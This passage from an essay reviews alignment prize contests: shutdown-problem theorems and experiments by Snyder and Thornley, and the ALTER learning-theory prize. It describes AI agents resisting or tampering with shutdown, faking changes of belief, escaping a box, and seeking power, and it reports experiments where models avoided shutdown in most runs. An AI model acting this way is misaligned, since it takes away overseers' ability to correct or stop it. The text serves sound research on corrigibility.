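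This could help a system whose goal is already to do what people value, and the paper assumes such a system. But an agent could predict human values perfectly and still pursue something else, so the calculation leaves out much of what makes goal misgeneralization hard. The idea was new to Wentworth, whose main criticism was that the entry did little to develop it technically. De Font-Reaulx had warned that the entry offered no solution anyone could yet put into practice.

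All three entries were theoretical proposals. Progress on the CoinRun example came from an experiment four months after the deadline. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an ordinary agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.5%. Another agent, which kept learning in the new levels without being told its score, turned back for the coin in a situation where the ordinary agent stayed stuck.

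### The other entries on shutdown

Soares praised both Thornley and Snyder for engaging technically with the shutdown problem. The two $6,000 prizes went to less mathematical work.

Nelson proposed making an agent want to be shut down because it would learn something as a result. After a shutdown, people would correct the agent's beliefs about its goal and perhaps put it back to work. An agent that was unsure of its goal might even accept some loss of ability in return for better beliefs. But it would lose this reason to want a shutdown once it was certain of its goal. Soares and colleagues had already argued that uncertainty is not enough, because the programmers may have made a mistake in telling the agent how to resolve it. An agent told to find out what makes people feel most satisfied might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging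 people.

Nelson saw other risks, including that an agent might fake a change of beliefs to get back to work. Ngo thought the proposal couldn't work until people had ways to find out what powerful models believe, but called it a step towards understanding an agent that expects its makers to modify and reuse it.

Perez and colleagues had language models write 154 sets of test questions. Paid human checkers agreed with 90–100% of the answers that the models had marked as showing a given trait. Besides the greater expressed desire to avoid shutdown, the researchers found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinion back to them. Ngo said the paper "gets the ball rolling" on automated tests, though he found the tests themselves limited. Most of the paper was not about shutdown, so the contest probably didn't prompt it. Perez had advised the organisers, so they divided the $6,000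 among the other three.

Betley received an honourable mention for an unusual proposal to give a boxed AI system the goal of being shut down as soon as possible, with solving a hard problem as one way to achieve it. If the system escaped, it would have no reason to seize resources, because it could send a shutdown request. The proposal deliberately creates the desire for shutdown that Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid. Betley admitted that the system might first build a more dangerous one to ask for advice. A reader worried that the original system might destroy anything that could switch it on again.

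Daniel Eth proposed training copies of a model to have bad traits, such as seeking power, then subtracting the resulting changes from the original. Eth acknowledged that a single misstep might create the kind of system the method was meant to prevent.

Leon Lang's *Experiment Idea: RL Agents Evading Learned Shutdownability* described a test in a simple grid world. An agent would learn to stand still whenever it heard an alarm, because it would lose points for moving. It would also learn what earplugs do, but would not have any while it was learning to obey the alarm. Lang predicted that the agent would put in earplugs as soon as it could, to avoid losing time to the alarm. Lang did not want to run the experiment and was looking for someone else to do it.

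Lang's case also shows how hard it is to credit the contests with finding new researchers. Lang lists an Open Philanthropy grant of over $76,000, more than all seven final prizes together, to move his doctorate from information theory to AI safety. The grant began two months after his honourable mention, but he had written the entry for an alignment training programme, so others in the field had already found him.

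### The dispute over the panel

The judges drew criticism as soon as the organisers named them. A commenter called Jan thought the two problems were well chosen but the panel would look very odd to machine learning researchers. Jan found that the four judges had published one first-author paper between them at the field's top conferences, Langosco's paper on goal misgeneralization. Jan said it would look as if alignment researchers had hundreds of thousands of dollars but could not find one senior machine learning researcher to take them seriously.

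The organisers replied that Ngo worked at OpenAI, that Langosco was a doctoral student at Cambridge, and that other researchers had cited Soares more than 500 times. They thought this made the panel reasonably but not extremely well qualified. Several machine learning researchers had also seen the plans before the launch, and none had called them extremely weird. Jan still guessed that more than 60% of the people in his lab would react badly if they looked at the panel.

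Sam Bowman, who was among those worried about the subjective criteria, was helping with another contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, which had a partly quantitative scoring system, a larger panel and outside reviewers. That contest looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse, which can be measured. The organisers of AI Alignment Awards had a good reason not to copy its scoring system, since nobody had defined their two problems well enough. But they could still have used a broader panel, and the choice of judges matters more when the criteria are vague.

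Koen Holtman had worried about how the panel, and Soares and Wentworth in particular, would treat modest proposals. His worry became more relevant when the two, who were half of the four judges announced, turned out to be two of the three who chose the winners. The organisers had invited Holtman to email them about becoming a judge, but he was not among the seven people they thanked for judging. The published comments, however, give little sign that the panel insisted on radical ideas, and include praise for a survey of model behaviour and several modest first steps.

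### Whether the answer already existed

Holtman's more serious objection was that the shutdown contest overlooked existing mathematics. When asked for examples, he posted a long list of papers, some of them his own. Several developed the "indifference" method, which gives an agent exactly enough reward to make up for being switched off, as in the cleaner example with *c* = 100. Others described agents that stop and ask a supervisor when unsure. He complained that Soares and colleagues had started a myth that corrigibility was extremely hard, when they had proved only that one approach failed.

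Two readers doubted that the papers settled the matter. One suspected that the methods would work only for agents too limited to do anything very impressive. The other thought it would be a big deal if Holtman had solved the 2015 paper's version of the problem, but considered that version a toy problem. A theorist can prove that an agent with certain goals won't resist shutdown, but developers still need a way to train a system that has those goals. This is hard, as the CoinRun agent shows, because a system can learn the wrong goal even though its reward is correct. Holtman replied that people could only speculate about the difficulty until such systems existed. He was optimistic partly because he expected regulators to ban the most dangerous designs.

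When the results came out, Ryan Carey, who had won a prize for work on corrigibility in 2018, described a forthcoming paper that bears on the dispute. He and a co-author had found, for each earlier corrigibility method, a case in which the agent behaves unsafely. They proposed a different standard, under which the agent must obey a shutdown command, the human must be able to tell when to give one, and the agent must avoid actions, such as juggling dynamite, that would cause a disaster once it stops.

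## The winning results on the shutdown problem and their later use

The two top winners started from the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues that had posed the shutdown contest's question. Soares and colleagues had considered an agent that maximises expected utility, which is the average of its possible scores, weighted by how likely each one is. They showed that such an agent often has a reason to stop people pressing its off button, as when the robot cleaner hides from its owner, or to get them to press it, as when the cleaner knocks over a plant pot.

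One repair they studied was to compensate the agent for shutdown, as when the cleaner gets 100 points either way. In the general version, the compensation adjusts itself so that the agent always expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. The agent then acts as if shutdown were impossible, which leads it to accept terrible bets. Suppose someone offers the cleaner a bet that adds one point if it keeps running and subtracts a million if its owner switches it off. Taking the bet raises the cleaner's score for running to 101. The compensation then rises until shutdown is also worth 101, which cancels the million-point loss. The cleaner therefore takes the bet even if its owner is about to press the button.

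Maximilian Snyder described this flaw in *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, using paperclips instead of points. He posted it under the name Audere (2023) the day after the contest closed.

### Snyder's proof

Snyder won $11,000 for proving that no cleverer form of compensation can avoid the problem entirely. He considered two conditions that a designer might want an agent to meet:

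- *Sane pure bets.* If two actions make shutdown equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- *Weak indifference.* If one action has higher expected utility than another in the event of shutdown, and also higher expected utility in the event of no shutdown, the agent prefers it.

An agent that breaks the weak indifference condition will influence the button to make shutdown as likely as it prefers, even if the result is worse for it both when the button is pressed and when it isn't.

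Now give the agent four possible actions.

| Action | Chance of shutdown | Utility with shutdown | Utility without shutdown | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 9 |

A is better than B in both events (11 against 10, and 1 against 0), so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer A to B. B and C carry the same chance of shutdown and B has the higher expected utility, so sane pure bets requires it to prefer B to C. C is better than D in both events, so it must prefer C to D. D and A carry the same chance of shutdown and D has the higher expected utility, so it must prefer D to A. These preferences form a cycle, so someone could charge the agent a small fee for each swap indefinitely.

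Snyder's own version is a story about a war between Northland and Southland. The agent can bet on either country, and a courier carries the bet to one of them. The courier argues for peace so persuasively that whichever country he visits will probably surrender, and he charges extra to carry a bet against that country. The table uses Snyder's utilities multiplied by ten, with one added, which changes none of the comparisons.

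The proof shows that no agent can meet both conditions in every possible choice without having circular preferences. It applies to every utility function that gives different scores to at least two outcomes, because one can always construct four actions like these. Snyder also showed that the problem remains if weak indifference is replaced with a milder rule, that the agent is indifferent between actions with equal results in both events. If X beats Y in both events, one can construct an action Z with X's results and Y's chance of shutdown. The agent must prefer Z to Y under sane pure bets and be indifferent between X and Z under the milder rule, so it must still prefer X to Y.

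A designer can still give up one of the conditions. Snyder recommended looking for agents that violate one in clear, limited ways without becoming dangerous, and the proof doesn't show that such agents are hard to find.

One reader doubted that sane pure bets was desirable. Suppose an AI system wants to raise human intelligence. It can run careful studies with people's cooperation, or release a virus that makes people cleverer but also makes them love the system too much to switch it off. If both plans make the chance of shutdown almost zero and the virus works faster, sane pure bets favours the virus. The reader sketched an agent that gives fixed weights to how well things would go with the button pressed and unpressed, instead of using the actual probabilities. Such an agent would look irrational by the usual standards, but Snyder's result had persuaded the reader that this might be a good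 thing.

### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley's entry, which won $16,000, showed that the shutdown problem isn't confined to agents that maximise expected utility. The entry contained two theorems, and the published version, *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024), has three.

Thornley proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that prefers what follows when nobody presses its shutdown button will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers what follows a press will reliably try to cause it. He assumes that the agent can do either or leave the button alone, that tampering uses no resources, and that the agent doesn't mind tampering as such. The agent must also think at least one step ahead, and its preference between two options must not depend on what else is available. If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must prefer X to Z. Finally, it must prefer higher chances of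 outcomes it prefers, and not care how probability is split between outcomes it finds equally good.

This would do no harm if the agent had no preference about when it shut down, but another theorem shows why a useful agent usually will have one. The theorem assumes *completeness*, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts. It can have a short or a long "trajectory", meaning everything that happens up to shutdown, and in each it can discover between zero and five facts. It prefers more facts to fewer when the length is the same. Suppose it is also indifferent between a short trajectory with three facts and a long one with two. It must then prefer a short trajectory with four facts to the long one with two, because it prefers four facts to three when the length is the same. By the same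 reasoning, the agent can be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long one. Of the 36 pairs of a short and a long trajectory, it can therefore be indifferent in at most six, and it has a preference in at least 30.

The theorem about patience deals with the assumption that tampering is free. An agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today is patient enough to be of some use. If it is indifferent between shutting down tomorrow and finding nothing tomorrow, it will give up today's 50 facts to prevent shutdown and find 101 tomorrow, and a more patient agent would give up more.

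### Why he gave up completeness

An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' assumptions, so Thornley considered whether a useful agent could violate each one and whether doing so would help.

Most of the candidates did badly. An agent that can't think one step ahead isn't much use. An impatient agent will give up less to tamper with its button, but it will also do less for its owner. The compensation that Soares and colleagues proposed makes an agent's preferences depend on the available options, and the researchers had already found faults with it themselves.

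The most obvious remedy is to train an agent to dislike tampering, but an agent punished for blocking its shutdown button might learn to dislike only blocking. It could still build a decoy button, make threats, or get another agent to block the button. Thornley thought nobody could yet tell whether an agent had learned a general aversion to tampering or only a collection of specific ones, and even a general aversion might be too weak to stop the agent when an opportunity was unusually tempting.

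That left completeness, and Thornley's February 2024 post, *The Shutdown Problem*, explains incomplete preferences with two examples. Someone choosing between two envelopes that each hold three dollar bills is indifferent, and would prefer either envelope if it held one more bill. Someone who can't choose between careers as an accountant and a clown probably still couldn't choose if the accountant's salary were slightly higher. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, a lack of preference that remains after some improvement to one of the options.

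He proposed giving agents such a gap between every pair of trajectories of different lengths. He calls the rule POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". The fact-finder would still prefer five facts to four over the same period, but it would have no preference between a long trajectory with five facts and a short one with none.

In practice, an agent's actions usually change the odds of an early or late shutdown rather than fix its timing. Say an agent is earning money, and leaving its shutdown button alone brings in $1 if shutdown comes early and $3 if it comes late. Blocking the button takes up the first step, so the agent earns nothing if shutdown comes early and $2 if it comes late. If blocking raises the chance of a late shutdown from 10% to 90%, it raises expected earnings from $1.20 to $1.80, so an ordinary agent blocks the button. Thornley's agent compares earnings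 separately for each shutdown time. It leaves the button alone because that earns more in both cases. This rule extends Snyder's weak indifference condition to several possible shutdown times.

Thornley (2025) proves that POST leads to this behaviour if the agent meets some further conditions. The main idea is that someone who is happy to toss a coin between two options would be foolish to pay to bias the coin.

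Snyder's proof means that such an agent must make some bad bets. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026), which Thornley co-wrote, states one version of his rule exactly. The agent adds up the utility it expects for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. Under this rule, Snyder's actions A and C each score 12, and B and D each score 10. The agent therefore chooses A, with an expected utility of 2, over D, with an expected utility of 9, although both carry the same chance of shutdown. Giving one event more weight could correct one of the two bets, but never both.

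It still bets better than the compensated cleaner, because it counts the loss in full and so would refuse the million-point bet. But it would accept a bet in which it gains two points if it keeps running and loses one if it is shut down, even with a 99% chance of shutdown.

### A reward for varied choices

Thornley's method of training such agents changes only the reward. The agent plays the same small game many times in a row, and earns less for a trajectory length it has already chosen often. In Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, a coin of value *c* collected in the *i*th game earns

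λ^(*N* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *N* is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length, *k* is the number of lengths available, *m* is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of that length, and λ is set to 0.9.

With two lengths, the multiplier in the first game is 1. In the second game, it is about 0.95 if the agent repeats its choice and 1.05 if it switches. After two identical choices, it is 0.9 for a third and 1.11 for a switch. Alternating would earn the most reward, but the agent can't do this because it has no memory of earlier games. If it chooses the long trajectory with probability *p*, its choices in any two games match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is lowest when *p* is one half. So the best policy is to choose each length with equal probability and then collect as many coins as possible in the time available. Thornley and colleagues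 proved this for any series of at least two games.

### The experiments

The games take place on small grids. In the main example of the 2024 paper, the agent has four moves, or eight if it steps on a button that delays shutdown. It can reach a coin worth 2 in the short game and one worth 3 in the long game.

Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with the new reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 games each. They measured "neutrality", which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses between two lengths evenly, and "usefulness", the share of the available coins it collects for the length it chose. The new reward produced neutrality of 0.99 and usefulness of 0.90, compared with 0.20 and 0.94 for the ordinary reward. In a separate test they left out the division by *m*, and neutrality stayed above 0.5 even when one coin was worth ten times as much as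 the other. This matters because nobody will know the exact value of *m* for an agent doing complicated work.

Each of these agents learned a single grid, so the results showed only that the reward worked on grids used in training. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others, none of which was a rotated or reflected copy of a training grid. With two standard training methods, neutrality on the new grids was 0.75 and 0.77. Usefulness was 11% and 18% higher than for agents trained with the ordinary reward, although those agents had done better on the training grids. The researchers had not expected the improvement on new grids, and suggest that random choices stopped the agents from memorising the training grids.

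They also trained two small language models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, as described in an updated account, *Towards shutdownable agents*. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered a good and a bad short trajectory and a good and a bad long one. Before training, Qwen gave the long trajectories a probability of 99.5% and Llama gave them 79%. After training, both models gave them a probability within two percentage points of 50% on new kinds of task, and almost never chose the bad options.

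The most informative test used 500 prompts of a kind missing from the training. The model could choose to make shutdown more likely to come later rather than sooner. Like blocking the button in the money example, this choice raised its expected score but lowered its score for every possible length. The average probability of making this choice fell from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. It was the most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training and on fewer than 1% afterwards.

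So training on the simple rule did carry over to the intended behaviour. But a model that picks options according to these probabilities would still give something up to delay shutdown 23% to 30% of the time, which is far too often for a safety measure. Llama also generalised too broadly from its training. In a control test, it became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score for every length. All these models chose from lists of written options, whereas the agents Thornley worries about would have to find their own ways to resist shutdown.

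### Would the gaps survive?

Some theorists doubt that a very capable agent could keep its preferential gaps. Suppose a man has no preference between working as an accountant and working as a clown, but would rather be a well-paid accountant than a badly paid one. He could give up a well-paid accounting job to become a clown, then give up clowning for a badly paid accounting job. Each swap would seem acceptable to him, but he would end up with a worse job than he started with. An agent that learned to avoid such losses might do so by forming preferences where it had gaps, which would give it reasons to resist shutdown again.

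*The Shutdown Problem* replies that agents with gaps can choose in ways that avoid these losses. The clown, for instance, could refuse any job worse than one he has already given up. A capable agent can therefore keep its gaps without becoming easy to exploit, but this doesn't show that training will make it keep them, which Thornley's contest entry listed among its limitations.

Thornley also hoped to avoid most of the problem of goal misgeneralization. If training an agent to be neutral about shutdown is as unreliable as training it to share human values, neutrality is no use as a backup. Thornley and colleagues think neutrality should be easier to train, because trainers can see exactly how long each trajectory was and because the rule is simpler than human values. They have not yet compared how reliably agents follow neutrality and other safety rules outside training. The best evidence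 so far is the results on the 500 prompts, which show a large but incomplete effect.

Another gap in the proposal concerns agents that build other agents. A reply in the discussion under *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST does not guarantee an agent won't do this. The agent would create a helper if doing so looked good enough for every possible trajectory length. The reply adds that exact copies would also be neutral, and that the agent wouldn't use extra resources to build helpers in secret, so people would probably notice. This is reassuring about copies, but less so about an agent that can easily start a different model trained by someone else.

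### Thorstad's criticism

The most detailed outside criticism is *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad (2026). Thorstad accepts the mathematics of Thornley's theorem about the button but questions whether it describes the situation that matters. He compares an agent to his dog, which would prefer to eat something disgusting it has picked up but drops it when told to. An agent might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to obey. Thorstad thinks that anyone who uses the theorem to predict catastrophe must first show that agents would ignore such warnings.

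Thorstad is also unconvinced by experiments in which models resisted shutdown. In the one he examines most closely, Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models at the time avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% and 2% for two of them, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the resistance, and notes that no model was doing anything harmful.

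These arguments bear mainly on how often a backup would be needed. Thorstad's dog is already well trained, while Thornley's proposal is for agents whose other training has failed.

Thorstad also objects that neutral agents forgo rewards. Suppose a game lasts two moves, and stepping on a button adds three more and puts another coin within reach. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand more coins. The neutral agent still gets full marks for usefulness, because the measure counts only the coins available in the game length the agent chose.

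Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness, and say that rewarding the total number of coins would train agents to prefer longer lives. They rely on Thornley's argument that a neutral agent in the real world would work much as a person might if they were certain they couldn't change the date of their death. That person would still have reasons to do good work, but wouldn't spend any time avoiding accidents. An owner who wants a robot to look after itself would have to accept some loss, and nobody has yet measured how large that loss is in realistic work.

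### Who has used the results

Soares expected Snyder's proof to be a useful tool for analysing proposals, since each must give up one of the two conditions and justify the choice. Hardly anyone seems to have used it this way. Apart from the reader who cited it in support of an agent with fixed weights, two later posts link to it, Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* and one on whether people with strict moral rules can be led through a series of choices back to where they started. Thorstad does not cite it, and neither experimental paper mentions it in its review of related work, although it identifies what an agent must give up to behave as both experiments intend.

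Thornley's entry has led to further work, most of it by Thornley himself. The philosophy journal *Philosophical Studies* published his theorems in 2024, and Thornley and colleagues published the first experiments in a machine learning journal in 2025. Six other people have co-written the two experimental papers. In October 2026 Thornley and others released *ShutdownMod*, which turns recordings of AI agents at work into tests of whether they resist shutdown. These tests could provide more realistic evidence than the earlier experiments.

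Outside that group, Sami Petersen has worked on how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid exploitation. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, a post that grew out of discussions with Petersen, describes this work as meant to complement Thornley's approach. Thorstad's paper is a critique that addresses both the theorems and the experiments. No other research group appears to have trained agents with Thornley's reward.

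### What the prize may have caused

The contest probably deserves some credit for the first version of Thornley's proposal. It set the question and the deadline, and he describes his February 2024 post as a shorter, updated version of his entry. The judging may also have influenced his later writing. Soares had wanted the entry to be much more condensed and to say more about what happens when agents violate the standard assumptions of expected utility. Thornley did both, though as an academic preparing the work for a journal, he might have done so anyway.

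The prize is harder to credit for the three years of work that followed. Thornley was a decision theorist at the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre in Oxford, when the theorems came out, and has since moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In 2023 he also published work on how agents with incomplete preferences should make a series of choices, so he had other reasons to be interested in such preferences, which are central to his solution. The $16,000 would pay for about seven weeks of one person's time at $10,000 a month. According to the acknowledgements in the experimental papers, the Future Impact Group and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research helped to start the project. Both programmes match people who want to do such research with experienced supervisors.

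## The ALTER prize: $50,000 for a theorem, and one entry

Anyone competing for the ALTER prize had to contribute new mathematics to a single research programme, whereas Thornley and Snyder chose their own theorems. Most people would first have had to learn the programme.

### What the agenda hopes to prove

Vanessa Kosoy set out the learning-theoretic agenda in the 2018 essay that won $7,500 from the AI Alignment Prize. Mowshowitz and Slepnev found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the topic. They most valued its explanation of why Kosoy was working on these problems, which was detailed enough for others to disagree with. Kosoy updated it in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), partly to help people enter the ALTER prize.

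The goal is a general mathematical theory of agents, meaning systems that build models of the world and use them to plan. With such a theory, someone could describe an AI design mathematically and prove that, within the mathematical model, it pursues its users' goals. The proof would be only as reliable as the model's assumptions. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure system still fails if someone uses their birthday as a password. But she would rather check a clear list of assumptions than trust a long series of informal arguments, any of which might contain a mistake.

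Many of the theorems are about regret, which is how much less reward an agent collects than it could have if it had known from the start which of its hypotheses was true. If regret over *T* rounds grows like √*T*, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, falling to a tenth when there are 100 times as many rounds. If the reward reflects what people want, a limit on regret is partly a guarantee of alignment, though specifying such a reward is itself a hard problem.

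Theorists usually prove these limits by assuming that one of the agent's hypotheses describes its surroundings exactly. That assumption is implausible in the real world, especially when it contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, neither simulation ever finishes.

### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, deals with this by letting a hypothesis describe only part of the world. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over what might happen, where an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives just one. The agent judges each action by the distribution in the set that is worst for that action.

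Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor, where it has a 60% chance of arriving on time, or cross a courtyard, where people get in its way. It knows only that its chance of arriving on time through the courtyard is between 40% and 90%. A Bayesian robot that treats every value in that range as equally likely will average them, get 65%, and cross the courtyard. An infra-Bayesian robot compares the courtyard's worst case, 40%, with the corridor's 60% and takes the corridor.

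The people in the courtyard may behave differently every day and react to what the robot did last time, so the 65% may be meaningless. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the similar example of a household robot that can predict objects fairly well with fixed probabilities but can describe people only with a set.

A robot that always expected the worst and never learned would miss a lot of good routes. Suppose it also considers a second hypothesis, that the courtyard chance is always between 70% and 90%. If this is true, a robot with low regret must eventually arrive on time nearly 70% of the time or more, whatever people do within that range. If the real chance is a steady 80%, both hypotheses are true, because 80% lies in both ranges. Under Appel and Kosoy's definition of regret, the robot then has to meet the better of the two guarantees, which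 is 70%, but doesn't have to discover the 80%.

### Learning when mistakes are permanent

One of the prize's eight topics was learning in the presence of "traps", which are changes that an agent can't undo. Kosoy's overview explains the difficulty with two possible worlds. We can picture each world as a panel with two buttons, where the agent can press only once. One button earns the agent a point in every later round, and the other earns it nothing. The good button is A in the first world and B in the second.

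If the agent presses A with probability *p*, it can expect to lose (1 − *p*)*T* points in the first world and *pT* in the second. One of these is always at least *T*/2, so the average loss never shrinks. No learning method can help, because the agent can only find out which world it is in by pressing a button.

A contribution to this topic would add a realistic assumption and prove that learning becomes possible again. As a toy example, let the agent wait before it presses, and let each round of waiting bring an independent hint that is right 80% of the time. If it waits *n* rounds and follows the majority of the hints, a standard inequality limits its chance of choosing wrongly to e^(−0.18*n*). Its expected regret is then at most

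*n* + *T* × e^(−0.18*n*).

Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that waits for 42 hints loses at most about 47 points on average. Without hints, it loses at least 5,000 in one of the two worlds.

That is a textbook exercise and would not have won the prize. Real environments rarely supply free and reliable hints, so ALTER suggested starting instead from a way of acting already known to be safe. An entrant might have proved how far an agent can depart from it, and how quickly, without falling into a trap. ALTER's other suggestion was about computing time. When there are traps, finding the best plan is NP-hard even for an agent with a few simple hypotheses, so no known method always works in a reasonable time. Entrants could study whether the problem gets easier if the agent may use only plans that need limited memory.

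Kosoy had already studied agents that sometimes hand control to a human adviser and learn from the adviser which actions are safe. A critic of the 2018 essay pointed out that an adviser who doesn't understand nuclear reactors can't tell whether the AI system's plan to build one is safe. Kosoy suggested that the adviser and the system could both write down their reasoning in a kind of diary, and hoped someone could analyze this formally. A theorem that did so would have suited the prize well.

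### The rules

Kosoy announced the prize on 17 September 2022 and gave people until 1 October 2023 to enter. One reader was pleased with the long notice because they had often become interested in other contests only after those had closed.

Entrants could work alone or in teams, and could submit work they were also publishing elsewhere. They needed a new theorem that was difficult to prove, or an unexpected new definition with a range of natural properties. The announcement listed four sets of existing results that would have counted as substantial when they were new. One was the central definition of infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of agents that don't treat their own viewpoint as special when they reason about the universe. LessWrong estimates that the post presenting it takes 42 minutes to read and the two posts of proofs another 46, but anyone new to the subject would need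 longer.

Kosoy would choose three finalists. According to ALTER, she would then judge them with Appel, Adam Shimi and Daniel Filan. Each judge would give a score from 0 to 4, and the best entry would win the main prize only if its total was at least 12 out of 16. The winner could also be considered for a research post.

The rules excluded the judges and anyone ALTER employed or supported. This was a sensible protection against favouritism, but it also ruled out some of the few people who already knew the mathematics.

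### The result

ALTER (2023) reported in June that the prize was still running. After the deadline, a reader asked under the announcement whether anyone had entered. According to the reply, there had been one submission, which was not good enough to win. The reply did not include the entrant's name or topic, or whether the entry had gone to the full panel.

ALTER had promised to announce a winner publicly but had made no promise about what it would publish if nobody won. Its update that December described plans for the agenda without mentioning the prize, and so did David Manheim's *ALTER Israel* (2024) the following May.

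### Why only one person or team entered

The most obvious explanation is the amount of mathematics. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* recommends parts of 15 books, on subjects from computational complexity to category theory, and then six papers on reinforcement learning before it reaches the agenda itself. Someone with a doctorate in learning theory would already know much of this, but most readers of LessWrong would not. One of them wrote under the announcement, "Sadly, I'm far from good enough."

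The money was not enough to make up for that. At the $10,000 a month used earlier, $50,000 pays for five months of work. Someone with a one in five chance of winning could justify only a month's work for the money, and few people could get through the reading in that time, let alone prove a difficult theorem. The possible job made winning more valuable, but a qualified mathematician could look for a salaried post without first working unpaid for months. Kosoy had advertised one five months before announcing the prize.

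Lack of guidance probably mattered too, though entrants had some help. Kosoy expected to comment on well-written research proposals, and she or Appel often answered technical questions on a chat server. But she published the overview seven months after announcing the prize, when less than half the time was left, and the reading list a month after the deadline. She argued in the overview that the agenda had many problems ready for people to work on in parallel, but they may have been ready only for people who already knew the theory.

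Kosoy's own career may help explain why she thought independent entrants could manage. In an interview with Petillo, she described herself as self-taught. She worked in the software industry and did alignment research in her free time until the Machine Intelligence Research Institute noticed her posts and offered to pay her. While the prize was running, however, ALTER reported that the first researcher it had hired for the agenda had been less successful than it hoped. Kosoy now planned to give new researchers more guidance and to hire people only once she understood concretely what they would do.

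The high threshold explains why nobody won better than it explains why there was only one entry. Other alignment contests also had demanding judges but still received dozens of weak entries. People can easily overestimate their own essays, but they know when they have no theorem or new definition to submit.

A general lack of interest is a less likely explanation. By December 2023, well over 100 people had filled in a form for anyone interested in mathematical alignment. Filling it in took much less effort than proving a theorem, though, and many of them may not have had the time or training to enter.

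### How the agenda advanced without the prize

Most of the later progress came from people with salaries or grants. In 2023 Lightspeed Grants gave ALTER $316,900, more than six times the value of the prize, for learning theory and mathematical alignment. An independent American project that ALTER supported hired the mathematician Gergely Szucs that year and Appel in 2024. Kosoy also began teaching newcomers through MATS, a programme that pairs them with established researchers. MATS's *Agent Foundations* page describes the aim as a mathematical account of agents that could lead to provably aligned AI. By May 2024 her students had produced work on infra-Bayesian bargaining and on the running time of a type of abstract machine.

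Appel and Kosoy's 2025 paper, announced as *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, is the sort of work the prize asked for. It extends a measure of how much an agent may still lose when its observations can barely distinguish the true hypothesis from its current beliefs. With this measure, they proved that regret in one standard form of reinforcement learning can be limited to growth like √*T*, where *T* is the number of attempts at a task. The best earlier result had it growing like *T*^(2/3). For a million attempts, √*T* is 1,000 and *T*^(2/3) is 10,000, before other factors. Appel and Kosoy were both judges, so they couldn't have won the prize with this paper.

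*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies a learner that may give several answers at once. Suppose the true rule allows rain or snow tomorrow. A forecast of "rain or snow" is correct if it rains, but "rain, snow or sunshine" is wrong whatever happens, because the rule excludes sunshine. Kosoy proved that for any class of rules, the number of mistakes the best possible learner makes over *N* forecasts is either roughly constant, about √*N*, or about *N*. For 10,000 forecasts, √*N* is 100.

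The 2025 paper on regret did not address whether a computer could run its methods in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, answered this for one simple case, in which the agent faces the same choice repeatedly and the reward depends linearly on its action and the outcome. In their simplest method, the agent keeps a record, very small at first, of the outcomes it considers possible. It picks the action with the best worst case among those outcomes, repeats it *n* times, and averages the outcomes it observes. If the average falls outside the record, the agent enlarges the record to include it.

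The agent needs only a few such enlargements, and each adds at most about *n* to its regret. Averaging over *n* rounds also leaves an error of about 1/√*n* per round. Total regret over *T* rounds is therefore about *n* + *T*/√*n*, ignoring slowly growing factors. For a million rounds, blocks of 10,000 make both terms equal to 10,000. A better method reduces regret to about √*T* and still runs in polynomial time. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several slightly more general versions of the problem are NP-hard, and they call the result a small step towards alignment.

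The first working infra-Bayesian learning agent came from outside Kosoy's group. Fourteen participants and a mentor built it in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, which also helped to start the experiments on Thornley's proposal. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026), the agent had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents in a test where some probabilities were unknowable. It can handle only simple problems with a limited number of outcomes, where one choice doesn't change the situation for the next, and this excludes most of what makes traps difficult.

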